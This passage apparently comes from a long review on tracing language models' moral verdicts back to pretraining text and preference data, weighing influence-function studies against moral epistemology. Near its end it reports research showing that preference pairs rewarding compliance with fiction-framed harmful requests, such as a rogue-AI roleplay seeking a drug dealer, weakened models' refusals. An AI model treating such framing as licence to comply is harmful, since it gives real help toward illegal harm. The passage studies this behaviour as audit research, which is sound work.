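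A verdict's written explanation raises a similar problem. In a much-debated example from Keith Lehrer, a superstitious lawyer believes his client is innocent of a murder because of a card reading. He then finds a complicated but sound argument for the client's innocence and accepts it, but without the cards, the argument could never have overcome his wish to see the case solved. Lehrer thinks the argument can give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman thinks the belief isn't justified if the cards alone sustain it.

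A model may write an excellent argument that an act is wrong even though a preference for stern answers determined its verdict. The user can test this by adding a fact that defeats the argument. If the verdict doesn't change, it probably didn't rest on that argument. A high influence score for some preference labels wouldn't show whether it did, since those labels may have taught the model to follow such arguments.

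### Copying from a reliable source

A model that only repeats conclusions could still be worth consulting. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps gives directions. Many people feel something is wrong with relying on the app, even if its answers are true, though they happily rely on the map. Howell locates the problem in the character of the person who needs to defer, or who is changed by deferring, and not in any inability to pass on moral knowledge.

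Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, surveys the debate about "pure" moral testimony, which is a moral judgment that somebody passes on without the reasons for it. On her own account, such testimony can transmit knowledge but usually not understanding. Understanding why an act is wrong requires the ability to

- follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong,
- explain it in one's own words,
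- draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in a similar but different case,
- give the right reasons for the conclusion, and do the same in a similar but different case.

The abilities that involve a different case are very close to reason-tracking. The Repeater might follow and give explanations by reciting the essay, but it fails when the case changes so that the friend releases the woman. If the essay was reliable, the Repeater's answer in the original case may be correct, and a user who trusts it may even gain knowledge. But a reliable source doesn't give the Repeater the abilities Hills describes.

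*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that her account is too narrow and can't explain why first-hand experience matters for moral understanding. It proposes that understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong. Explanations matter less on this view, but an ability still has to show up in more than one case.

Whether the user should care depends on what they want from the model. A reliable Repeater is good enough if they want a correct answer about an ordinary promise. Hills cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at spotting the subtler kinds. Jones thinks he should accept the word of women who are better at it. Relying on a Repeater becomes a problem in unusual cases, which its source may not have covered.

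A copied verdict also need not remain a copy. Howell points out that someone may ask for advice, see the reason behind it and from then on hold the belief for that reason. Similarly, a model might first learn to call a broken promise "wrong" from a bare label and then learn from other text when promises lapse. A trace could correctly show the label's influence and still mislead readers into thinking the model was only repeating it.

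### Evidence from arithmetic and geometry

The best evidence that attribution can be relevant to how a model generalizes comes from research on simple mathematics problems. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated whether models solve these problems by retrieving answers they have seen or by applying a method. They used EK-FAC on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and scored 5 million passages of 512 tokens each (about 2.5 billion tokens) sampled from across pretraining.

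Each model got 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions. The smaller model's reasoning questions were two-step arithmetic problems, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and problems on finding the slope of a line through two points. The larger model got the same slope questions, plus linear equations.

Ruis and colleagues found the answers to 55% of the factual questions in at least one of the 500 passages scored as most influential for the smaller model, and to 30% for the larger. Among the top passages for reasoning questions, they found the answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. For 13 of the 20 sums, they found answers to individual steps elsewhere in the sample, in passages that had not scored highly, so a lack of answers in the sample doesn't fully explain the result.

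Text that showed a method scored highly. Passages explaining how to calculate a slope, in equations or code, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger. One was a short JavaScript function for finding the equation of a line.

Ruis and colleagues also compared the scores of all 5 million passages between every pair of questions. Passages that influenced one slope question tended to have a similar influence on other slope questions with different numbers. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation, and neither did most pairs of control questions that looked similar to the slope questions but required no reasoning. The layout of the working seemed to explain part of the correlation between slope questions.

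This comparison makes the study unusually informative because it varies the case as well as the data. Different pairs of points generally give different slopes, so a passage that helps the model with all of them can't do so by containing the answer. It probably helped the model learn how to calculate a slope.

The evidence has gaps. The sample was a small part of the pretraining data, so rare passages outside it might have contained the answers and had more influence. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely because the top passages were so relevant and the sums are so simple. They also left out the fine-tuning data, although fine-tuned models wrote the answers. In a separate test, they removed high-scoring examples from a fine-tuning set and retrained, which lowered accuracy more than removing random examples did, but they couldn't run this check on pretraining. Each passage typically had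 less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, as one would predict if reasoning draws on a broad range of text. Unexpectedly, however, the influence on reasoning was slightly more concentrated in the top passages in the larger model.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tested a related idea by training models on abstract, structured data before ordinary language, code or mathematics, and found that this improved the later training. The result fits the claim that models can learn procedures separately from subject matter, though the experiment didn't trace any answers to their sources.

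Moral reasoning may well differ from finding slopes, most importantly because many moral cases share an answer. A page containing only "never break a promise" could raise the log-odds of "wrong" in a hundred promise cases, and its scores would then be strongly correlated across them. That pattern is evidence of a method when the task is finding slopes, but the Repeater would also produce it for broken promises.

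Ruis and colleagues also traced the full written working, while the user is tracing a one-word verdict. Tracing the model's explanation of the verdict would give more text, but as the superstitious lawyer illustrates, the explanation may not be the verdict's actual basis. Ruis and colleagues could choose tasks on which the models were right at least 80% of the time, but people disagree about the right answer in the case of a promise to a dead poet, and about what method would find it.

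### Tracing the difference between two cases

The best reply on behalf of attribution is the contrast suggested earlier, which traces the difference in log-odds between two versions of the promise story that differ only in whether the friend released the woman. Because the influence formula is linear in the quantity it traces, a document's contrastive score is just

score on the original case − score on the changed case.

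| Document | Original case | Friend released her | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A page repeating that promises must be kept | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |
| A discussion of when promises lapse | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| The essay, in the Applier | +0.8 | −0.6 | +1.4 |

An ordinary trace ranks the repetitive page above the discussion, while a contrastive trace reverses the order. The contrastive trace also separates the two invented models, since the essay scores 1.4 in the Applier but 0 in the Repeater. So attribution misses reason-tracking when the user traces one case at a time, but the claim that it *must* do so is too strong.

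This method is a proposal for moral verdicts. Testing it would require many pairs of stories in varied wordings, including pairs that differ in an irrelevant detail, such as the day the friend died. Documents that score just as high on the pairs with irrelevant differences would probably score high for any change in the story.

The scores would be noisy. If each ordinary score has an error of 0.3 and the errors are independent, the difference between two scores has an error of about 0.42, which is as large as the discussion's whole score. Errors shared by both versions would cancel, so the real error might be smaller, and averaging over many pairs would also reduce it.

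A high contrastive score would still have several possible explanations. The document might matter only because of the word "released". It could be a legal glossary, for example, in which the word often appears near "no longer liable". Retelling the story without that word, perhaps by having the friend say that she should do as she likes with the poems, would help to test this explanation. A score of zero is ambiguous too. A document that taught the model what a promise is could raise both log-odds equally, even though the model might be unable to tell the cases apart without it.

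The method also can't determine which features should affect the verdict, so someone has to decide beforehand that a release matters and wealth does not. If the two stories differed only in whether the friend was rich or poor, the same subtraction would find the documents that made the model more protective of the rich, and the scores would not show that this is a prejudice.

The user can tell that the Applier responds to the release from the difference between its two answers, 2.0 and −0.4, without a contrastive trace. The trace would add where that difference came from. This could help a developer who wants the next model to respond to releases too, since it would indicate which documents to keep.

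## What tracing moral answers to pretraining text has shown

Attempts to trace moral answers to pretraining text have used less precise methods than contrasting two versions of one story. One team searched the training data for the wording of a model's answers. Another calculated influence scores for large regions of a corpus, mainly for tests of social understanding but also for some moral tests. A third changed models' training text and measured how their stance on animal welfare shifted. This method gives the best evidence about causes, but the experiment involved very little text.

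### Matching the wording of an answer

OLMoTrace, the search system by Liu and colleagues, keeps only the rarest word-for-word matches it finds, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It measures rarity by multiplying the frequencies of the tokens in the match. A match can't run past the end of a sentence, split a word, or be part of a longer match. The system then retrieves up to ten passages containing each match it kept and ranks the documents by the words they share with the question and the answer.

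The search is fast because Liu and colleagues sorted in advance every position in the training data by the text that follows it. Finding a match is then like looking up a word in a dictionary, and a single lookup finds the longest match for a given starting point in the answer.

Because OLMoTrace prefers rare stretches of text, it tends to pass over short moral verdicts. Suppose that "a" makes up 1 in 50 tokens of the corpus, "is" 1 in 100, "wrong" 1 in 10,000 and "promise" 1 in 20,000. The phrase "a promise is a promise" then scores 10⁻¹⁴ and the word "wrong" scores 10⁻⁴, so the search keeps the phrase and drops the verdict. OLMoTrace can find text that resembles a model's explanation, but it is almost useless for tracing a one-word answer.

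In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied this search to moral questions. They mainly studied whether models judge differently in different languages, and tested 13 models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. For the tracing, they used OLMo-2-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model with public training data. The model reasoned step by step about each case before judging whether the act was permissible. They traced 26,382 of its answers in English and about 7,000 in the other languages.

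Only about 3.1% of the tokens in the English answers were part of a match with training text. The share was nearly the same whether or not the verdict agreed with the test's labels, and most of the matches were in the middle of the reasoning, not in the final decision. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model abstracts from varied training text instead of reproducing it.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. In their ethics statement, Farid and colleagues accept that a match doesn't establish that a document caused a moral judgment. The absence of a match doesn't establish that the document played no part. Low overlap does rule out that the model stitched its explanations together from long, distinctive passages. But an overlap of 3% might come from either the invented Repeater, which learned only that breaking a promise to a dying friend is wrong, or the Applier, which learned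 the argument. Both could put that judgment into new words every time.

The figure also needs a baseline. The training data contains 4.6 trillion tokens, so even a person who had never seen it would use some phrases that occur in it. Tracing human explanations of the same cases would show how much overlap to expect without copying. Equal overlap for correct and incorrect verdicts is unsurprising if the matches are mostly stock phrases that would appear in either.

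Farid and colleagues also report that 96.4% of the documents retrieved for English answers came from pretraining. This figure is weaker evidence that moral answers come mainly from pretraining than it seems, given the document counts that Liu and colleagues report for the same model's training data.

| Training stage | Share of all documents | Share of documents retrieved for English answers |
|---|---|---|
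| Pretraining | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| Midtraining (a shorter stage on selected text) | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| Post-training | 0.05% | 2.8% |

A random selection of documents would have included slightly more from pretraining. Surprisingly, post-training documents turned up about 50 times as often as their number would predict. They may have shaped the answers, or may just share their explanatory style. Farid and colleagues raise the question of style when they discuss languages in which later training data turned up more often.

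The models' agreement with human judgments varied greatly by language. On UniMoral, a set of dilemmas judged by speakers of each language, the models scored 0.75 in English (where 1 is perfect), 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The sources of the retrieved documents also varied. DCLM, a general web crawl, supplied more than 90% of the documents for English answers, 72% to 78% for Arabic, Hindi and Spanish, about half for Chinese and only 18% for Russian. Chinese answers had more matches in StarCoder, a collection of computer code, and Russian answers had more in data from later training stages. Most of the retrieved web pages were in the same language as the answer (97% for English, 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish).

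Farid and colleagues infer that similar moral abstractions emerge from different and often local training text. But an exact search for Russian words will mostly find Russian text, regardless of which text shaped the model's moral judgments. Grosse and colleagues found that English passages could influence larger models' answers in Korean and Turkish. OLMoTrace, which searches for exact matches, would miss such influence, so the same English essays could have shaped the answers in all six languages.

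The evidence for similar abstractions also comes from a different model than OLMo-2-32B, the one Farid and colleagues traced. They studied the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B. Utilitarian arguments (those that judge acts by their consequences for everyone's well-being) dominated in every language except Hindi, where arguments from duty dominated. So they haven't shown that any one model reasons alike in several languages after learning from different text in each.

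These results are compatible with the view that many verdicts have no particular source, but they would look much the same if a handful of documents had shaped every verdict without any of their phrases appearing in it.

### Averaging influence over regions of a corpus

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, calculated influence scores for whole corpus regions because they consider the scores of single documents too noisy to interpret. They sorted the pretraining data of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 by 24 topics and 24 formats, which gave 576 regions, such as question-and-answer forums about social life. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each region, 5.68 million in all, scored each document with TrackStar and averaged the scores within each region.

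Averaging is a sensible response to the sceptics. If each document's score has an independent error, averaging 10,000 scores makes the error 100 times smaller. But averaging doesn't reduce errors that the documents share. If the method favours short texts, for example, the average for a region full of short texts will still be too high.

Each region contributed 10,000 documents to the sample regardless of its size, so a region's score describes its typical document. Academic writing about science and technology accounts for 44 million documents in the corpus, about 1,300 times as many as the region that combines literature with customer support. The user in the promise case would want to know how much a region had contributed in total, and a huge region of slightly helpful documents could outweigh a tiny region of very helpful ones.

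The main test was SocialIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. Matlin and colleagues compared it with a science reasoning test (ARC-Challenge) and two sets of exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, one on social sciences and one on STEM subjects. Across the 576 regions, scores for SocialIQA correlated at only 0.06 to 0.22 with those for the other three tests, which correlated with one another at 0.53 or more. Technical documentation scored high for the other three, while conversational formats and topics such as literature and social life scored high for SocialIQA.

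Its top region was literature and customer support, which scored 16 standard deviations above the average region. This region had negative scores on the other three tests. Its documents are largely short questions and answers for book clubs, which helps explain the unusual label.

To check whether such text mattered, Matlin and colleagues used unlearning, further training meant to remove the effect of chosen data. For each topic, they made the model unlearn the highest-scoring documents and, separately, random documents from the same topic. HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), which hosts the study's data, reports that each high-scoring set had 200 documents and each random set had 1,000, with three training seeds per set. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost after unlearning the high-scoring documents than after unlearning the random ones, as the median of 72 comparisons per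 test.

| Test | Extra loss of accuracy, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, STEM subjects | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

Losing the 200 chosen documents lowered performance on SocialIQA more than losing 1,000 random documents on the same topic. This supports the view that influence can be calculated, at least for groups of documents, and matching the topic makes the test harder than a comparison with random text from the whole corpus. But the random documents didn't have to share the format, so part of the drop may come from losing conversational text in general. The same procedure gave a weak result for STEM, no clear result for social sciences and a slightly reversed one for science reasoning.

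Unlearning also differs from retraining without the documents. A model trained without the book-club pages might learn the same things from other text, as the no-source view predicts, whereas unlearning pushes an already trained model away from text of that kind. Matlin and colleagues claim only that the test supports the aggregate pattern, not that it identifies individual documents as causes.

They later repeated the study on Comma and DCLM-Baseline, two other models with 7 billion parameters and public training data. Unlearning again did selective damage in both models, but the influential regions varied with the corpus. This counts against the claim that social reasoning comes from literature, or from any other particular kind of text. Some of the variation may be noise, but it also fits the no-source view, on which many kinds of text can teach the same lesson. *How a Georgia Tech team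 used the open Olmo stack* (2026), an article from Ai2, the institute that built Olmo 3, warns that the results don't mean that simply adding literature will improve social reasoning.

### The moral tests

In an appendix, Matlin and colleagues applied the same scoring to four tests with moral content. ETHICS covers everyday moral judgments, MoralExceptQA covers when it is acceptable to break a rule, MORABLES covers the morals of fables, and the fourth is a group of MMLU questions on morality and other humanities. They treat only the MMLU group as main evidence. The other three are secondary, because the model did only a little better than guessing or because there were few questions.

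The final column of the table roughly shows the problem by giving the share of questions the model would have to know if it guessed all the others at random.

| Test | Questions | Accuracy | Accuracy from guessing | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, morality and humanities | 1,652 | 53.3% | 25% | 38% |
| MoralExceptQA | 148 | 63.5% | 50% | 27% |
| ETHICS, without its justice questions | 17,263 | 56.6% | 50% | 13% |
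| MORABLES | 709 | 26.0% | 20% | 8% |

The model scored 42.6%, worse than guessing, on the justice questions in ETHICS, and Matlin and colleagues left those questions out of the secondary evidence.

Low accuracy is a problem for attribution because the method traces the answer marked as correct, whether or not the model chose it. The model gets more than 40% of the remaining ETHICS questions wrong, and for those the scores would measure what pushes it towards an answer it did not give. The region scores also average over all the questions in a test. If half of the correct answers condemn an act and half excuse one, the effects of text that makes the model more condemning in general will roughly cancel out, even though a user who doubts the promise verdict would want to find such text.

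The highest-ranked documents look strange. Among them, the region with the best average score for ETHICS was customer support about adult content. For MoralExceptQA it was software tutorials, for MORABLES it was spam about software development, and for the MMLU questions it was organizations' news about travel. One tutorial about adult content scored very high for every moral test except MoralExceptQA. It also scored very high for tests of negotiation, implied meaning and pronoun reference.

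The grammar experiments in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* showed that odd documents aren't necessarily errors. But a tutorial that ranks high for both the pronoun and fable tests probably helps with something the tests share, perhaps their question format. Matlin and colleagues list these documents by number without quoting them.

Whole regions of the pretraining text can also score high on moral tests without being specific to them. Documentation about politics averaged 3.47 standard deviations above the mean across the social and moral tests, one of the highest scores of any region, but it averaged 3.57 on the comparison tests, which included science questions. A region that helps about equally with both sets of tests isn't a source of moral judgment in particular, so Matlin and colleagues describe such regions as broadly supportive. They didn't run unlearning checks for any of the moral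 tests, so we don't know whether removing the high-scoring text would change any moral answers.

Their closest experiment to such a check concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, feel or intend. They made the model unlearn text from each of the 24 topics in turn, then tested whether it could still understand hints, recognize a faux pas and interpret stories in which people don't mean what they say. Unlearning text about social life lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on their main measure, while unlearning science text had no clear effect. Yet social life had only a middling influence score, and across the 24 topics, the ranking by influence was almost uncorrelated with the ranking by how much unlearning reduced accuracy.

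This result favours the sceptics. On the one additional test where Matlin and colleagues compared influence scores with an intervention, the scores failed to pick out the topic that mattered most. Parts of the test were too easy for the model to be very informative, which may have hidden some agreement between the scores and the intervention. But the moral tests are too hard for the model, and there is no obvious reason to expect the scores to do better on them.

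### Changing the text

In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn changed the training text instead of only scoring it. They built 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals. The passages in each pair describe the same situation but differ in one of ten features, such as moral vocabulary or hedging. In a pair about an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft, for example, one passage mentions a "moral duty" to free it and the other a "protocol".

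For each feature, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on the 100 passages with the feature and another on the 100 without it. They used five seeds and two models that had only been pretrained, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, for 200 training runs in total.

They then tested each model on 50 questions, each with two prewritten answers. One answer favours the animals' welfare, and the other acknowledges the concern but reaches a different conclusion. Both use nearly the same words about animals, so familiarity with the vocabulary alone can't explain a preference for one. The preference score is the average log-probability per token of the pro-welfare answer minus that of the other answer, which is a version of log-odds adjusted for length. The table shows how much higher the score was after training on passages with the feature than on passages without it. Brackets mark effects that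 were not statistically significant.

| Feature | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | (+0.013) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | (+0.043) |
| Evaluative claims | +0.164 | (+0.039) |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Events happening now, not years ago | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
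| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

The tenth feature, writing in the first person, made no clear difference. The effects on Llama are sizable. Over a ten-token answer, 0.174 per token adds up to 1.74 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of the pro-welfare answer by almost six.

Because Brazilek and Dunn controlled the text, this is much better evidence of causation than a match or an influence score. It shows that 100 short passages can shift a small model's moral stance, and that their wording matters. But the model was trained on these passages last, and the same 100 passages scattered through trillions of tokens of pretraining might have no measurable effect. The five seeds also varied only the training, so the significance tests don't account for the possibility that a different set of passages would have given different results.

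The figures in the table are gaps between two kinds of text, so a feature can have a positive gap even if training on text with that feature weakened the model's original stance. Before fine-tuning, Llama's preference score, which reflects its concern for animals, was 0.774. Training on passages with emotion words lowered the score to 0.656, and training on passages without them lowered it to 0.485. Moral vocabulary raised it to 0.891.

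Both models preferred the pro-welfare answer to 48 of the 50 questions before Brazilek and Dunn trained them. That starting score may be the most interesting number for anyone asking where moral verdicts come from. The models must have acquired the preference in pretraining, but the experiment wasn't designed to find out from which text.

Brazilek and Dunn had first tried to answer their question with MAGIC, by far the most accurate attribution method in Ilyas and Engstrom's tests. As the number of pairs grew from 100 to 1,000, the effects shrank towards zero, and the largest ones changed sign between versions of the dataset. Brazilek and Dunn blame the similarity of the passages. Two passages that differ in a few words have almost the same gradient, so subtracting one gradient from the other leaves mostly noise from the order of training. A trace of the difference between two nearly identical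 promise stories could have the same problem.

Next, they measured how well the fine-tuned models predicted text about animal welfare. Moral vocabulary and hedging seemed to have strong effects, but the effects almost vanished once the passages in each pair contained nearly the same animal-welfare words, so the models had learned those words rather than the stance.

This weakens a finding from Gnauck's study of advocates' Wikipedia edits, that prediction error dropped after further training on the edited text. Brazilek, who also worked on that study, and Dunn now object to this kind of measure because such measures do not separate what a model has seen from what it concludes. MAGIC gave usable results in the Wikipedia study, but the researchers compared each edit with a random piece of Wikipedia on a different topic, so the method could detect a change of subject but not a change in how someone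 writes about the same animal.

The two studies also seem to disagree about which writing matters. In the Wikipedia study, concrete statements about companies' commitments had more total influence than evaluative scorecards. In the later experiment, evaluative claims strengthened the pro-welfare stance relative to neutral ones, and concrete detail weakened it. The studies used different kinds of concrete writing (company commitments in one, details like the feel of cold steel in the other), but their different measures might be enough to explain the conflict, because text can make a model better at predicting what people write about a subject without changing which side the model takes.

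The list of features also matters to the debate over whether a moral judgment's origins can discredit it. A stance that strengthens with the severity of the harm depends on something morally relevant. But certainty had the largest effect on Llama, and in the ventilation example the "certain" passage only reports that sensors have confirmed the animal's presence. The evaluative passage praises a crew member's quick work. Neither passage makes a claim about how people should treat animals, so neither fits Brazilek and Dunn's explanation that a model learns the positions its training text asserts.

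If training on text about reliable sensors and competent staff makes a model's answers show more concern for animals, that training was not responding to moral reasons. A critic could use this as the tracking premise of a debunking argument, but only for a model like Llama. On Mistral, severe harm had the largest effect, and neither certainty nor evaluative claims had a clear effect. The critic would also have to show that such text was the main basis for a particular verdict. Someone who thinks that a judgment's sources reveal little about whether it tracks moral reasons could reply that the 50 questions never varied the facts of a case, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of the models would have changed its answer if the facts had been different.

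## What tracing answers to preference labels and example responses has shown

Post-training data seems a better place than pretraining text to look for the source of a moral verdict, because there is much less of it and every item teaches the model how to answer. Researchers have had some success tracing models' behaviour to preference labels and example answers, but they mostly measured refusal, formatting, flattery or length. A few measured political lean or the values a model expresses, which are closer to moral content, but none of the studies traced a verdict that an act is right or wrong.

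### The influence of a preference pair

The loss on a preference pair, unlike the loss on a document, depends on how the model compares two answers. With direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, the loss that *RbtAct* (2026) gives, crediting Rafailov and colleagues, comes to

*L* = −log σ(*M*), where *M* = β [log (π(A) / π₀(A)) − log (π(B) / π₀(B))].

Here A is the preferred answer and B is the rejected one. The current model's probability for an answer is π, the probability before DPO began is π₀, and β is a constant. The margin *M* measures how far training has moved the model towards A and away from B, and it starts at zero for every pair.

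The derivative of −log σ(*M*) is −σ(−*M*), so the gradient is

∇*L* = −σ(−*M*) β [∇log π(A) − ∇log π(B)].

Whatever the two answers have in common tends to cancel inside the brackets, so the model learns little about promises from a pair in which both answers condemn breaking one.

The factor σ(−*M*) shrinks as the model learns the pair, from 0.5 at margin 0 to about 0.018 at margin 4. Suppose one label taught the model, early in DPO, to prefer "wrong" in the promise case, and the pair ended training with a margin of 4. The pair's gradient then has about 1/28 of the weight it had at the start. A calculation on the finished model could rank the pair near the bottom, even if it did more than any other pair to produce the verdict.

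The inverse Hessian can make up for some of this, because a pair the model has learned also contributes less curvature. In a toy model whose only parameter is the margin of a single pair, the curvature is σ(*M*)σ(−*M*), which is 0.25 at margin 0 and 0.018 at margin 4. Dividing the gradient's weight by the curvature gives scores of 2 and 1.02, so the learned pair still scores about half as high as the unlearned one. But damping undoes most of this correction, and with a damping constant of 0.1 the scores are 1.43 and 0.15. Methods that follow the whole training run, such as MAGIC, avoid the problem by counting each pair's effect when the model learned from it.

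Another way around this is to estimate the effect of reversing a label. Koh and Liang's formula for an altered example uses the new gradient minus the old one. Reversing a label changes the weight on the bracket from −σ(−*M*) to +σ(*M*), a difference of exactly 1 at any margin.

| Margin at the end of training | Weight if the pair is deleted | Weight if its label is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
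| 2 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 1 |

At margin 4, the predicted effect of reversing the label is about 56 times that of deleting the pair. So if the labeller had picked the other answer, the effect could have been large, even if skipping the pair would have had almost none.

Margins can also change during later training. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) examined models trained with DPO in two stages. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training, only 39.3% of held-out helpfulness pairs gained margin, and the pairs on which the model had been most confident lost the most. If training pairs behave the same way, a small final margin could mean that the model never learned the pair, or that it learned it and then partly forgot it.

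The scores also depend on what the investigator traces. Investigators often check whether a pair's chosen-minus-rejected gradient agrees with the gradient on a validation set of trusted preferences. According to *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), such scores can overfit the validation set. This is a concern when the set is very small, as it would be with only a handful of cases about promises.

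### Reaching back through several training stages

The ordinary influence formula assumes one dataset and one loss, but a chat model is trained on several datasets with several losses. Grosse and colleagues' calculations covered only pretraining. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) connects a tuned model's output to its pretraining text. An earlier version of the method, from 2020, covered only classifiers on top of a frozen language model.

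They treat fine-tuning as minimizing its own loss plus a penalty, (α/2)‖θ − θ_pre‖², for moving away from the pretrained parameters θ_pre. If a change in the pretraining data shifts θ_pre by a small Δ, the tuned parameters shift by α(*H*_tune + α*I*)⁻¹Δ, where *H*_tune is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss and α*I* adds α to the curvature in every direction. Substituting the earlier expression for Δ gives

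influence of *z* on the verdict = −α ∇*m*(θ_tuned)ᵀ (*H*_tune + α*I*)⁻¹ *H*_pre⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ_pre).

(Bao and colleagues leave out the minus sign and the first α, so their scores have the opposite sign and a different scale.)

The new factor multiplies the pretraining effect in each direction by α/(*h* + α), where *h* is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss in that direction. With α = 1, 9% of the effect remains where *h* = 10 and 67% where *h* = 0.5. If the example answers include many verdicts about promises, they constrain the model tightly on that subject, so a sermon from pretraining can have little effect there. On a subject that the example answers never cover, most of the sermon's influence remains.

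How well the filter works depends on the penalty, which developers don't usually apply. Bao and colleagues add it afterwards because they assume that fine-tuning leaves the parameters close to their pretrained values, and the choice of α then affects how much credit pretraining gets. They also shortlist pretraining documents by similarity of meaning, which could exclude an influential story on an unrelated theme. The method did better than the single-stage formula on their test of tracing facts. For a model trained on example answers and then on preference pairs, the method would need another factor for the extra stage, which would add its own approximation errors.

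### Detecting biased labels

The clearest success with influence functions on preference data concerns reward models. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), Min, Lee and colleagues used them to look for labels that favoured an answer for a bad reason. They made two versions of a set of 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's public helpfulness data, reversing 6.56% of the labels in one to favour longer answers and 4.17% in the other to favour flattering and agreeable answers. They then trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on each version.

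To find the reversed labels, the researchers traced the reward model's loss on a small set of trusted pairs back to its training data. The set for length had 2,629 pairs in which the better answer was also concise, and the set for flattery had 171 pairs in which the better answer was objective. The researchers suspected that training pairs that raised this loss had reversed labels.

Min and colleagues report that influence scores detected biased labels with an AUC of 0.8 for length and 0.711 for flattery. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen biased pair scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unbiased one, so guessing would give 0.5. Other scoring methods reached about 0.6. Influence scores also detected more of the biased labels than GPT-4o did at the same false-alarm rate, by 5.3% for length and 14.8% for flattery.

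When biased labels are rare, scores with an AUC of 0.711 can flag far more good pairs than biased ones. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the good pairs would catch about 31% of the 626 pairs with flattering labels. Of the 1,630 pairs flagged, only about 190, or 12%, would have flattering labels. An auditor could use such a list to decide which labels to read first, but throwing out every pair on it would remove mostly good ones.

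The method also found problems that nobody had planted. People checked the 100 most suspicious pairs in the original data, using the trusted set for length, and judged 47 of them mislabelled, compared with 13 out of 100 random pairs. (They judged 38 of the suspicious pairs correct and 15 a tie.)

The method depends heavily on the trusted pairs. Around 50 were enough, but when Min and colleagues took them from a different dataset, the AUC for detecting biased labels fell to 0.620. An auditor looking for labels that made a model too harsh about broken promises would likewise need trusted promise cases, and those cases would already contain a view about how harsh is too harsh. The auditor could use influence scores to apply that view to thousands of labels, but not to arrive at it. This limits how much such a search could help with the selective debunking of labels.

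Min and colleagues tested only the reward model, not a language model trained with it. A biased label might change the reward model's scores without changing any of the language model's verdicts, perhaps because during reinforcement learning the language model rarely produced the kind of answer that the bias affected.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) try to predict, before training, what a preference dataset will teach a model. They apply their method to Dolci, the roughly 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3. Most of the researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models and presents the method, in *Predictive Data Debugging*, as part of its platform for developers.

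Many of Dolci's labels came from a rule of thumb or a GPT model rather than from contractors. Ettinger and colleagues used the rule to order some of the pairs in the set for their Instruct model and had the GPT model judge others. If an Olmo verdict came from these labels, the user would have to ask how reliable the rule and another company's model are.

The analysis has four steps and relies on a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognizable thing, such as a refusal or a table.

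1. Run both answers in every pair through the model and record which features are active.
2. Group features that tend to be active together, and group pairs whose answers have similar content, ignoring which answer won.
3. For each group of pairs, measure how much more often a group of features appears in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, and subtract the same figure for the rest of the dataset.
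4. Keep the effects that have the same sign in two separate halves of the data.

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues ran DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and compared its answers before and after. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the features changed (R² = 0.9). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58), and many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. The test prompts came from Dolci itself, so the model may change less predictably on unfamiliar ones.

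The most important finding was that training on Dolci makes models more likely to comply with harmful requests. In some pairs, the preferred answer complies with a harmful request framed as fiction, and the rejected answer refuses. In one such pair, the user asks the model to play a rogue AI in a world without ethics and find a dealer who can supply a certain substance. After DPO, the model complied more often with similar requests, such as one about a thriller character who illegally modifies a handgun.

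Bhalla and colleagues then measured refusals in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including two Olmo models. DPO made them refuse fewer harmful requests, but also fewer harmless ones, so the pairs seem to have weakened refusal in general. The researchers tried several ways to stop this:

- **Data filtering** removes the pairs that teach the unwanted behaviour.
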